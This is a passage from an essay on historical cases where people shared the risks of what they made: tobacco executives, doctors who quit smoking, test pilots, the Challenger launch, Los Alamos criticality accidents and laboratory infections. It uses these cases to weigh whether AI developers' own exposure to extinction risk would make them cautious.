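A tobacco executive's risk of lung cancer depended mostly on whether he smoked. Selling cigarettes to other people did not add to it, and if the evidence frightened him, he could quietly stop smoking and keep his job.

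In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and several American researchers, linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco executives met in New York in 1953 and agreed to "go along with a public relations program on the health issue", as quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *How the spin doctors talked up tobacco as thousands died* (2002). They would maintain that the cancer claims had no scientific basis. According to Nautilus, several chief executives first acknowledged the risks under oath in 1998, about four decades after leading executives had learned of them.

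Some tobacco executives certainly smoked. Joseph Cullman, who ran Philip Morris, smoked for most of his life and died at 92, according to an obituary in the New York Press. In *Death from Smoking in the R.J. Reynolds Family*, Patrick Reynolds describes the heart disease and emphysema of his half-brother, R. J. Reynolds III, whom he calls addicted to cigarettes. But Patrick Reynolds is an anti-smoking campaigner, and his half-brother was an heir to the R. J. Reynolds family, not an executive who decided what the company told the public. No survey of smoking among tobacco executives seems to exist. Without one, nobody can say whether they smoked less than other businessmen after 1950, as we would expect if they feared their own product.

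More is known about the statistician Ronald Fisher, who smoked a pipe and worked as a paid consultant for British tobacco manufacturers. In the late 1950s he argued that the link between cigarettes and cancer might not be causal, because the same genes could make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. He also emphasized an odd finding from Doll and Hill's first survey, that lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than other patients to say they inhaled.

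Fisher could have taken the fee and stopped smoking. He carried on, which suggests he believed what he said, although he smoked a pipe, which carries a smaller risk of lung cancer than cigarettes. Being exposed may even have made him less willing to accept the evidence. A man who enjoys smoking and has done it for decades has two reasons to hope it is harmless, and both grow stronger the longer he smokes. People who could be hurt may therefore look for reassurance rather than the truth, contrary to what the self-preservation argument assumes.

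### British doctors who gave up smoking

Doctors who smoked faced the same risk as Fisher, and many of them drew the opposite conclusion. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to every doctor in Britain to ask about their smoking, and more than 34,000 men replied. The first results, published in the doctors' own medical journal in 1954, showed that their death rates from lung cancer rose with the amount they smoked.

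Over the next twenty years, roughly half of the doctors who had smoked cigarettes gave them up, well ahead of British men in general. Doll had stopped smoking while working on the earlier survey. Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s, the death rate from lung cancer fell by more than a third among male doctors, while it rose slightly among all men in England and Wales. In later follow-up, doctors who went on smoking died about ten years earlier on average than those who had never smoked. Those who stopped at 60 gained about three years of life, at 50 about six, at 40 about nine, and at 30 nearly all ten.

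This is the best evidence so far that exposure can make people careful, and the doctors who quit showed the strongest form of restraint. Their restraint needed conditions that the factories lacked. The doctors understood the evidence and could quit without asking an employer. Quitting also made a real difference to their own risk, whereas stopping would have done little for a radiologist whose worst doses were twenty years in the past. Few doctors earned anything from cigarettes, so they had only a pleasure and an addiction to give up. Even so, about half of the smokers continued for at least two decades after the first warnings.

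Doctors also differed from tobacco executives in training and temperament, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of money. But addiction alone cannot explain why executives defended cigarettes, because thousands of addicted doctors accepted the evidence and many of them quit smoking.

### What remains of the contrast with AI developers

Some of the people who made these products were harmed by them. Midgley had lead poisoning before the Bayway deaths, and radium killed the man who had invented the paint and founded the company. So AI developers who say that they too would be at risk are not in as new a position as the self-preservation argument implies.

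These industries still differ from AI development, because people in all three could escape most of the danger without ending the business. Midgley could leave the mixing to other men, Roeder could stay in his office, and an executive could stop smoking and go on selling cigarettes. Fear for their own safety therefore gave them a reason to change their habits or jobs, but hardly ever a reason to withdraw the product. An AI developer couldn't escape extinction by making such changes, so the same fear would be a reason not to build the system at all.

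The factories also show why this may not be enough. Nobody at US Radium appears in the record as exposed, informed and in charge at the same time. Von Sochocky was exposed and in charge, but he did not understand the danger until he had lost control. Roeder was warned and could have acted, but he faced little risk himself. The painters faced the greatest danger, and most of them learned of it only after they had left. Leman did not believe in the danger even with sores on his arms and a Harvard expert in front of him. Extinction would expose everyone at an AI company equally, but not all of them would believe in the danger or be able to stop the work.

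## Test pilots and experimental aircraft

Test pilots fly new or modified aircraft to learn how they behave and where they become dangerous. Unlike the dial painters, test pilots knew that their work could kill them, and when something went wrong the harm came within seconds rather than decades. They could refuse a flight or break one off, but they had much less say in whether an aircraft went into production. Their case shows how personal exposure to a risk affects people's behavior when the danger is known and immediate.

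### How many died

The claim that about one test pilot a week died in the 1950s is widely repeated without a source, and it cannot be right for the US Air Force alone. Eppley's *History of the USAF Experimental Flight Test Pilot School* (1963) records that in July 1952 the service had 19 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, its main centre for test flying, and 40 at a second centre in Ohio. One death a week would have killed nearly all of them within a year. The figure might hold for all the world's air forces, navies and manufacturers combined, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

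The base's official historians give a lower number. *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), by the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, reports at least 13 deaths there in 1948, which it calls a particularly tragic year, but warns that the surviving records are very incomplete. That count, about one a month, doesn't separate pilots from other crew. It includes Glen Edwards, for whom the Air Force renamed the base. More than 51 of the base's streets are also named after people who died in test flying, according to the web page that carries Chuck Yeager's *I Never Lost a Pilot While Flying Chase*. At one death a week, about that many people would have died in a single year.

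Calculating a death rate from these counts requires knowing how many people were flying. Insurers would have wanted to know the rate, but the index to the Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation* (1956) has no entry for test pilots, although it has entries for crop control, paratroopers and autogiros. The report's figures for other pilots at least provide a comparison.

| Pilots in the United States | Period | Flying deaths per 1,000 pilots a year |
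|---|---|---|
| Insured airline pilots | 1952–55 | 1.5 |
| Crop-control pilots | 1953–54 | 10.5 |
| Navy and Marine Corps aviators | 1952–55 | about 10 |
| Air Force fighter pilots | 1951–54 | 27.4 |

The figure for fighter pilots was still 26 in 1954, after the fighting in Korea had stopped, so the war does not explain it. At that rate, an air force with 1,900 fighter pilots would lose one a week, so the claim about test pilots may have begun as a figure for ordinary military flying. Test pilots flew less proven aircraft but were more skilled, and their own rate is unknown.

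Another figure that people apply to test pilots actually covers all career Navy pilots. It comes from Tom Wolfe's *The Right Stuff* (1979), a journalist's account of military fliers and the first American astronauts. In a later foreword, Wolfe cites a military doctor's finding that a career Navy pilot had a 23% chance of dying in an accident. This is believable, since at ten deaths per 1,000 pilots a year, nearly a fifth would die over twenty years.

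The record of the X-15, a rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space, is much more complete. Twelve pilots made 199 flights in it between 1959 and 1968. Michael Adams died on the 191st, when his aircraft went into a spin at more than five times the speed of sound and broke up, and Jack McKay was seriously injured in an emergency landing in 1962, according to This Day in Aviation. One death is too few to give a reliable rate, but one pilot in twelve is a high proportion. By contrast, the Air Force Test Center announced in October 2001 that the team testing the F-15 fighter had flown 40,000 hours over more than 29 years without a serious mishap. Much of that flying came after the F-15 entered service, so the comparison overstates how much safer testing became. Still, a fighter test programme of the early 1950s could hardly have expected such a record.

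### How test teams reduced the danger

Flying's *Flight Test Safety* describes the working philosophy of the 1950s as "fly, crash, fix, fly". Teams often waited for an accident, corrected the fault, and flew again to test the fix. The alternative is to approach danger in small steps. Engineers predict how an aircraft should respond at a slightly higher speed or altitude. The pilot flies to that point, moves the controls a little and comes back, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction. If the two agree, the pilot goes a little further on the next flight; otherwise the team stops until it knows why they differ.

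The Bell X-1, the first aircraft to fly faster than sound in level flight, followed this pattern. The manufacturer's pilots took it to 0.8 of the speed of sound (Mach 0.8) before the Air Force's pilot, Yeager, took over. He passed Mach 1 on his ninth powered flight, in October 1947. The aircraft carried about 500 pounds of instruments, whereas engineers testing America's first jet five years earlier had measured the force on the control stick with a modified fish scale. Better instruments let teams learn from near-accidents as well as crashes. In October 1954, Joe Walker lost control of an experimental jet called the X-3, then recovered it. Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, used the flight's recordings to begin working out what had happened. The aircraft carried most of its weight along a long, thin fuselage, which could make its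 nose swing violently up, down and sideways at high speed. This effect, called inertia coupling, was also causing crashes of a new fighter, and the engineers' findings led to a fix.

The base at Edwards gave pilots some protection. Early jet engines often cut out in flight, and a pilot who could not restart his engine could glide down to the base's 44-square-mile dry lake bed. A chase plane flew alongside to watch for trouble the test pilot might miss. Yeager recalls flying chase for Walker when Walker's speech on the radio became slurred and incoherent. Yeager realized that Walker was short of oxygen, and that kind of shortage dulls a pilot's judgment before he notices anything wrong.

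Simulators let pilots rehearse flights and likely emergencies on the ground, but their warnings help only if somebody acts on them. By the summer of 1956, Pete Everest had made nine powered flights in the rocket-powered X-2, reaching Mach 2.87, and had reported that its controls were only marginally effective at high speed. Simulations and wind-tunnel tests suggested severe instability near Mach 3. The programme nevertheless let Mel Apt, on his first flight in the aircraft that September, reach Mach 3.2, faster than anyone had ever flown. Moments later the X-2 tumbled out of control, and Apt died.

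Ejection seats gave pilots a way to escape. To learn what forces a body could survive, the Air Force doctor John Stapp and his team strapped themselves to rocket sleds that stopped abruptly. Medical opinion held that people could safely endure about 18 times the force of gravity, but Stapp survived 48. He used what he learned from his own exposure to design better harnesses for other people. But ejection seats need enough height and time to work. Iven Kincheloe, who had flown the X-2 to a record altitude, died in July 1958 after his engine failed on take-off and his ejection was unsuccessful, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards history* (2017).

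Modern test teams do much of their risk planning in writing before a flight. Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Airforce* (2010) describes test and safety plans that can run to hundreds of pages. A hazard analysis for each manoeuvre lists what could go wrong, the causes, how to prevent it and how the crew should respond if it happens. Go/no-go rules list the conditions for a flight, such as a maximum wind speed and a working data link, and the team doesn't fly unless all of them are met. Because the team writes these rules beforehand, nobody has to argue for caution on the runway while an expensive crew waits.

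Teams also learn from each other's accidents. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Aircraft Accidents and Significant Incidents* is an 80-page table that lists the manoeuvre, the cause where known, and the deaths for each event. Fatal accidents have still happened despite written plans and decades of shared experience. In one entry, from April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet's wingtip struck the runway during a take-off with a simulated engine failure, killing all four people aboard.

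### Who asked for caution

Pilots have a good claim to credit for the sharing of accident reports. In 1955 they founded the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, which still holds symposia and has a safety committee. Engineers and doctors did much of the other safety work, including the instruments, the simulations and Stapp's harnesses. Nathan Rosengarten, a flight-test engineer, wrote the 1943 memo proposing that the Air Force concentrate its testing at the lake bed.

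Commanders introduced formal training. During the Second World War, Ernest Warburton, who ran flight testing in Ohio, copied the British idea of a school for test pilots. His successor, Albert Boyd, chose new pilots personally, put them through formal classes and later moved the school to Edwards. Boyd was in charge, and as an experienced test pilot he had also been exposed to the danger and understood it. Nobody at US Radium met all three conditions. He used his authority to add training and discipline, but there is no sign that he wanted to do less testing. In 1952, Edwards was trying to do its work with fewer than half the 40 pilots it needed by Eppley's figures.

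In 1953 Everest, the chief of flight test operations at Edwards, flew the prototype of the F-100 fighter and found that it became unstable at high speed. He recommended delaying production for substantial changes and another round of tests. The manufacturer, North American, considered the aircraft essentially ready and persuaded the Air Force to let a group of ordinary fighter pilots try it. They loved it, and the command that wanted the fighter cited their approval. The Air Force ordered it into production. In late 1954, four aircraft broke apart in the air within a short time, and two pilots died. By then more than 70 had left the production line, and the manufacturer had to modify every one.

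The two groups of pilots are unusually comparable because both risked their lives in the same aircraft. Everest found the instability he was trained to look for, while the fighter pilots, who lacked that training, were seduced by the aircraft's performance, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office. Sharing the risk gave both groups a reason to care whether the aircraft was safe, but it did not teach the fighter pilots how to detect instability. Their enthusiasm even helped to defeat Everest's warning, since a buyer could reasonably suppose that pilots would not praise an aircraft that was likely to kill them. The official historians have an interest in this story, because they use it to argue for independent Air Force testing.

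Trained test pilots did not always push for caution either. Scott Crossfield, who flew for the NACA, described Edwards as "an Indianapolis without rules", after the American motor race. He wanted to be the first to reach Mach 2, in a research aircraft designed for no more than Mach 1.6. He and the technicians taped over the gaps between its panels and waxed its skin to reduce drag, and in November 1953 he just reached Mach 2. Three weeks later Yeager took another aircraft to Mach 2.44 and nearly lost it to inertia coupling.

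### Why pilots accepted the danger

Most test pilots chose the work, but in the 1930s the Army sometimes assigned men who had not asked for it. Donald Putt, later a general, recalled that his orders came "out of the blue", according to Edwards Air Force Base's *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School History*. By the 1960s the test pilot school was receiving about 300 applications a year. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Sky High*, a former student counts 16 members in the class that entered in December 1963. He had wanted to fly the F-104 fighter since seeing a colonel walk past in an orange flying suit and spurs.

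The school sought precise pilots rather than daredevils, and it increasingly wanted them to have a degree in engineering or science. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Most Hazardous Occupation*, a writer on British test pilots describes most of those he has met as quiet, meticulous and patient. But the applicants were self-selected, since nobody who found the danger unbearable would apply, and a pilot who lost his nerve could go back to other flying. Some applied partly because of the danger. The astronaut Scott Kelly writes in an introduction to Wolfe's book that he read its opening chapters, which describe many pilots' deaths, as an aimless 18-year-old and decided that risking his life in the same way would give it meaning. He later became a Navy test pilot.

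This kind of selection weakens the self-preservation argument. Even if most people take more care when their own lives are at stake, dangerous jobs tend to attract people who don't. The doctors who gave up smoking had not chosen medicine for its risks, which may be one reason so many of them responded to the evidence.

Wolfe also attributes the pilots' calm to their habit of blaming pilots for their own deaths. He follows Pete Conrad, later an astronaut, and his wife Jane through a run of ten deaths among their friends. After each funeral, the survivors found something the dead man had done wrong. One had waited too long to lower his flaps. When another's controls failed, they said he was too inexperienced to recover. A third had passed out because a hose was missing from his oxygen system, and they could not believe that anyone would forget to check it. The wives wanted to shout that the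 machine had broken, but they were not supposed to say so. The deaths did not make the pilots feel less safe, because each believed he would not have made the same mistake. Midgley had similarly comforted himself by blaming careless workers for lead poisoning.

Wolfe's account is better evidence of how these men talked than of how often they died. The ten deaths include a crash near a Florida base and a failed carrier take-off, neither of which happened during test flying. He also wrote roughly twenty years after the events and presents the private thoughts of real people as if he had heard them. James Young, the chief historian at Edwards, points out in the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office's *Other Voices* that Wolfe knew Yeager's exploits only at second hand.

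The service histories confirm that the work was extremely dangerous, but they differ from Wolfe on how the Air Force explained its accidents. After the F-100 crashes, engineers blamed the aircraft and redesigned it. Official historians may prefer to remember the engineering and journalists the bravado, but both probably existed on the same base. A pilot could check a test plan line by line and still agree with his colleagues that a pilot who had died should have known better. The *Flying* article, written from inside the business, supports Wolfe on this point. It concedes that flight testers share other pilots' irrational feeling that "it can't happen to me", although they think of themselves as more analytical.

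### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to close a gap. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch, which went ahead at about 36°F (2°C).

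Nobody told the crew about this argument. Francis Scobee, the commander, and Michael Smith, the pilot, had both trained as test pilots, and their work had included judging whether a machine was fit to fly. Everest had at least been able to put his objection in a report, but Scobee and Smith had no chance to object, because the people who knew about the O-rings did not share the risk of dying if they failed.

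In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed their own rules and had not knowingly taken an unacceptable risk. She called this the normalization of deviance, a form of the normalization of risk. The launch looks like a case of moral hazard, in which managers under schedule pressure gambled with other people's lives, and Vaughan suspected something of the kind when she began her research.

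In 1981, engineers examining the boosters from the second shuttle flight found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The design did not allow for any erosion. They calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, and classed the risk as acceptable. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. They analyzed the risk at every step, and engineers who opposed the final launch had taken part in earlier decisions to fly.

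Vaughan also explains why the warning failed that evening. NASA expected engineers to support objections with data, and Thiokol's data were weak. Its engineers showed that gas had leaked past O-rings on the coldest launch, at 53°F, but also on one at 75°F. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which had launched in warmer weather. Including those flights would have made the effect of cold much clearer. In her account, pressure to launch also mattered, but mainly because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal long before that night.

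If Vaughan is right, making a manager fly on the shuttle would have helped less than one might expect. He might have questioned the engineers more closely or insisted on waiting for a warmer day. But people who share a danger also get used to it, as the test pilots did, and the chief executive who died aboard the Titan submersible went even though his own life depended on its hull. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. A manager who believed the second figure could have boarded Challenger without much fear.

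## Hand-run criticality experiments at Los Alamos

In 1945 and 1946, physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, brought lumps of plutonium to the edge of a chain reaction by hand. Two of them each made a mistake and died of radiation sickness within weeks. Unlike the Challenger crew, they knew what could kill them and could have stopped at any time.

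### What the experiments measured

When a neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of these neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. At the critical mass, the reaction just sustains itself. Bomb designers had to know that mass, but when the laboratory opened in 1943 they had only rough estimates. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) reports that nobody yet knew how many neutrons a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted to hear at once if experiments pointed to a serious change in the estimated mass.

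Surrounding plutonium with a material that reflects neutrons back into it lowers the critical mass. An experimenter could therefore start with a core slightly too small to be critical, add reflector a piece at a time, and count neutrons after each step. Suppose each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. A single neutron from an outside source then leads, on average, to a total of

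1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1, the critical point. Experimenters plotted the reciprocal of this total, which falls to zero at the critical point, and extended the line to predict where that would be. The prediction became more accurate the closer they went, so the most useful measurements were also the most dangerous.

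A tiny fraction of the neutrons from fission emerge seconds later. While the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, it grows slowly enough for a person to respond. With slightly more reflector, the neutrons that emerge immediately can sustain the reaction alone, and it multiplies faster than anyone can move a hand. This does not cause an atomic explosion. In the second accident, the core released roughly enough energy to boil a cup of water and did not melt, but the burst of neutrons and gamma rays killed the man holding the reflector.

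### Two accidents with the same core

Both accidents involved the same 6.2-kilogram nickel-plated plutonium sphere. It got the nickname "demon core" only after the second death, according to the Nuclear Museum.

On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan's surrender, Harry Daghlian was measuring the effect of stacking tungsten carbide bricks around the core. Two similar experiments had gone well that day, and the next was planned for the following morning. He started it at 9.55 that night instead, with only a security guard in the room (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979, *What Has Happened to the Survivors*). He was moving the last brick of the fifth layer into place when he noticed the neutron count rising fast. He tried to pull the brick away, but it slipped from his hand and fell onto the centre of the stack. He pushed it off, took part of the stack apart, and by his own estimate stayed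 nearby for at least ten minutes. His dose was about 510 rem (a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm), which is about 250 times the present yearly limit for workers. He died about 25 days later, aged 24.

Louis Slotin's accident came nine months after Daghlian's, on 21 May 1946. Slotin was about to leave for the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, and Alvin Graves, who was taking over some of his experiments, asked to see how he did one. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report by Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room checking bomb parts. According to Schreiber, Slotin first said he lacked the materials, then remembered that plutonium cores for the tests were there and offered to do a demonstration "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour.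 He explained that he was joking, because they all trusted Slotin's judgment.

The core sat in a hollow beryllium hemisphere, and Slotin lowered a second hemisphere over it, with his left thumb through a hole in the top. One edge of the upper hemisphere rested on the lower one, and a screwdriver blade held up the other edge. The screwdriver slipped and the upper hemisphere dropped. Schreiber saw a blue flash in the daylit room and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw off the upper hemisphere within a fraction of a second, but he had already received about 2,100 rem.

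Seven other people were present: Graves, Schreiber, Theodore Perlman, Allan Kline, Dwight Young, Marion Cieslicki and Patrick Cleary, a guard. Their doses ranged from about 37 to 360 rem. Graves received the largest, although Slotin's body had partly shielded him. Slotin died on 30 May. In a letter published in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, the physicist Philip Morrison wrote that the hospital had mistakenly put Slotin in Daghlian's old room, and that the two men died in the same bed.

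Some of the harm may have taken much longer to appear. The guard who was with Daghlian died of leukaemia 33 years later. One survivor of Slotin's accident also died of leukaemia, but the group is too small to show whether radiation was the cause.

### What the experimenters knew

Hempelmann and colleagues write that the physicists "fully appreciated" the danger. Earlier in 1945, both Daghlian and Slotin had taken part in an experiment called the Dragon, in which a slug of uranium fell through a ring of uranium compound and briefly set off a fast chain reaction. The operators released the slug with a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks. Two bursts were much larger than planned and irradiated them. That June, water leaked into a box of uranium cubes during another experiment, and the resulting reaction exposed three people to radiation.

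The best-known warning is harder to verify. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) and The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) both report that Enrico Fermi, who had led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, told Slotin he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on. Both appeared about seventy years after the event, and the remark may have been embellished by then. Slotin already knew the danger, since he had seen what happened to Daghlian. Morrison wrote that in the first days after his own accident, Slotin worried most about how closely his symptoms resembled Daghlian's.

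After Daghlian's death, the laboratory banned running hazardous experiments alone, and Slotin complied. Schreiber judged that Slotin had "nominally" followed the existing rules, since he had working neutron monitors, enough observers, and wedges to stop the upper hemisphere from falling. But the ban addressed only one feature of the first accident and still allowed experimenters to work with their hands beside the core. It also allowed an audience. Daghlian's accident exposed one bystander, while Slotin's exposed seven, most of whom had no part in the demonstration.

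Accounts differ on what happened to the aluminium spacers that kept the hemispheres apart, the only protection that did not depend on Slotin's steady hand. Schreiber thought they had failed, but admitted he had not been watching closely. Hempelmann and colleagues say Slotin had deliberately removed them. Cleary recalled that Slotin was still prying them out when the screwdriver slipped, though his account survives only second-hand. APS News reports that Slotin preferred to work without spacers.

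### Moving the operators away

The physicists worked by hand because they thought the remote-control equipment of the time was unreliable. They feared that its failure might cause a small nuclear explosion, whereas a careful operator could pull the pieces apart. Schreiber still took this concern seriously after the accident. He wrote that remote control would have protected everyone from this burst, but that without something to separate the pieces quickly, the burst might have become a real explosion, and "in this case, Slotin was that safety device".

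The laboratory solved the problem within a year. *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983) describes how the deputy director suspended all hand assembly and remote work began in April 1947. Operators now sat a quarter of a mile from the plutonium. The designers relied on gravity, which could not fail, to separate the pieces in an emergency. Managers had to approve a detailed procedure for each experiment, and any member of the crew could stop it. Over the next 35 years, radiation from these experiments did not kill or disable anyone.

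The experiments were delayed and then given added protection. The order came from a manager who had not been in the room. Schreiber, who had been there, recommended remote control wherever it was feasible and helped design the new machines. His own exposure may well have influenced him. Malenfant blames management for acting so late and calls it negligent for not demanding effective safety controls after the earlier accidents.

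Accidental bursts continued. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), the official American and Russian record, lists seven in experiments at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1962. In April 1952, for example, two people independently made the same calculation error, and nobody drew the required graph, which would have revealed it. The team put together more uranium than was safe, and the assembly went critical. Nobody received any radiation. Paxton recalled that the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!" at the first such burst, but with the operators a quarter of a mile away, none of the bursts was a disaster.

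Remote operation therefore protected people who were still making mistakes. The record shows no sign that this protection made them more careless, although the moral-hazard view predicts that it should have. Lady Godiva, one of the remote machines, safely produced more than a thousand deliberate bursts and had two accidents, whereas the hand experiments numbered in the hundreds and killed two people. The comparison is rough because these were different kinds of experiment, but it gives no reason to think that fear had made the hand operators safer.

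### Later accidents in the plants

Factories that processed uranium and plutonium faced the same hazard. Their accidents usually happened when too much dissolved material collected in one tank. McLaughlin and colleagues count 22 such accidents by the end of 1999. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one a year. From the mid-1960s the rate fell to about one every ten years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) lists the last American accident in 1978 and the last reported anywhere in 1999.

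McLaughlin and colleagues credit the fall in accidents to lessons from the early ones, specialist safety staff and closer attention from senior managers, who paid for narrow vessels from which neutrons escape easily. They also mention people who knew the risk directly from working on critical experiments, some of whom began writing safety guidance for the plants on their own initiative. The first American guide appeared in 1957. Their initiative is the clearest sign in the record that contact with the danger led people to take more care, and much of the benefit went to workers elsewhere. The accident counts are not adjusted for how much material the plants handled, so they cannot show how much safer each operation became.

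Human error was the dominant cause of every plant accident, and some of the people who made the errors were in great danger themselves. In December 1968, plutonium solution in a makeshift container went critical at Mayak, a Soviet plant in the Urals, and everyone evacuated. The shift supervisor insisted on going back. The radiation control supervisor went with him, but forbade him to go further when radiation levels rose. The shift supervisor tricked his colleague into leaving, entered the room alone and apparently tried to move or empty the container, which set off another burst of radiation. He died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one fatal accident to a supervisor who was too anxious to bring a process back within its limits before management noticed, and if they mean this one, he feared his superiors more than the radiation.

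### Why experts took the risk

Most radiologists and dial painters could be excused because they did not know of the danger or because it took years to show. Daghlian and Slotin had neither excuse. Stopping would also have made them safer with little inconvenience, since Daghlian could have waited until morning and Slotin could have told Graves to come back later for a prepared demonstration.

Haste played a part in both accidents, though the war was over and the reason for hurrying is unclear. Slotin's departure for Bikini gave him some reason to train his successor that week, but no reason to do it in two minutes. Schreiber criticized the speed of the assembly in his report, and Morrison called it "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". Morrison was a friend of Slotin's and praised him in the same letter, so his use of "usual" is some evidence that people had been working this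 way for a while.

There is less evidence for pride. APS News portrays Slotin as a man with some bravado, but the documents from 1946 contain more evidence of his colleagues' confidence in him. They had good reason to be confident. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists*, he had seen two of the first reactors start up and had assembled the core of the bomb for the Trinity test. Schreiber wrote that everyone present except Perlman and the guard knew enough to object, but nobody did. They relied on Slotin's judgment instead of their own, even though they shared the danger.

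Habit was probably the main reason the haste and confidence seemed reasonable. Operators had carried out hundreds of these experiments without harm, and Slotin had reportedly done this one almost a dozen times, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each trial carried a 1% chance of an accident, a hundred trials in a row would still be safe more than a third of the time. Someone who did one trial a week at that risk would have about a 40% chance of an accident within a year, which is close to what Fermi supposedly predicted. Malenfant thinks familiarity had bred contempt for the hazard, an example of the normalization of risk. Two days before Slotin died, Schreiber wrote that new rules alone would not prevent more accidents, and that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job.

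Experts elsewhere later died in ways similar to Slotin. Their deaths make it harder to defend the self-preservation argument by calling him an exception and citing hundreds of safe experiments as evidence that exposed people are usually careful. In April 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, stayed after hours to repeat the day's experiment with one change, though they had theatre tickets for that evening. They left a warning instrument switched off and did not move part of the reflector back to its safe starting position. As they lowered the other part by hoist, with the younger man guiding it by hand, the assembly went critical and killed them both. The investigators blamed overconfidence and haste. In June 1997, an expert at Sarov, another Russian weapons laboratory, was working alone, against the rules, to recreate an experiment that had succeeded in 1972.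 He had copied one dimension of the copper reflector wrongly from the old logbook. A piece of the reflector dropped onto the assembly, and he died within three days.

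## Infections among researchers who work with dangerous pathogens

Researchers have known since the 1880s that the organisms they grow can infect them, but they often could not tell when they were at risk. Unlike Slotin, who saw a blue flash and knew at once what had happened to him, a microbiologist who breathes in a few bacteria notices nothing, and may fall ill a week later without ever learning which piece of work was responsible.

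### Incomplete counts

The best-known count of laboratory-acquired infections began with a questionnaire that two American microbiologists, Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike, sent to 5,000 laboratories in 1950. Slightly more than half replied. By 1976, Pike had counted 3,921 infections and 164 deaths. In 1978 he added 158 infections and four deaths, bringing the totals to 4,079 infections and 168 deaths. *Effective methods for the inactivation of Francisella tularensis* (Azaki, Uda and colleagues, 2019) gives these totals. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Peng, Bilal and Iqbal, 2018) gives 173 deaths and credits the whole count to the 1976 survey, which does not match Pike's figures.

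Lynn Harding and Karen Byers searched published reports from the years after Pike's survey and at first found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths. They later extended their search to 2015 and found roughly 2,400 people who had fallen ill and about forty deaths, four of them miscarriages. The most recent worldwide count, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections reported between 2000 and 2024. Research laboratories accounted for 276 of these infections and eight deaths. Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, accounted for 227 infections and five deaths.

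All these totals are too low, and nobody knows by how much. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) searched news reports, government documents and journals, and listed 71 accidental or deliberate events involving especially dangerous pathogens. A 2019 review of the medical literature had found only three of them. In *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, Bang, Oh and colleagues (2022) collected 338 infections from a decade of published reports, and even among these the route of infection was unknown in 81% of cases.

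Calculating the risk per person from these totals requires the number of people who did the work, which hardly anyone counted. One exception is American work with "select agents", pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to health. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that 10,639 people had approved access in 2010, and that there were 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, none of them fatal. If the workforce stayed about that size, there was roughly one infection a year for every 7,000 people. The rate in British clinical laboratories was similar by 1994–95, at 16 infections per 100,000 workers a year. In 1988–89 it had been 83 according to Peng and colleagues, or 63 according to other reviewers.

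Deaths from infection are even rarer. *Mortality pattern among biological research laboratory workers* reports six deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases in a group followed until the end of 1994, where 3.8 were expected. The standardized mortality ratio was 1.58, but the confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 3.44, so the excess may be due to chance. The group's death rate from all causes was about half the expected rate, probably because people in steady employment are healthier than the general population. Modern researchers who continue to work at this level of risk are not being especially reckless with their own lives.

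### Ricketts, Prowazek and the Q fever outbreaks

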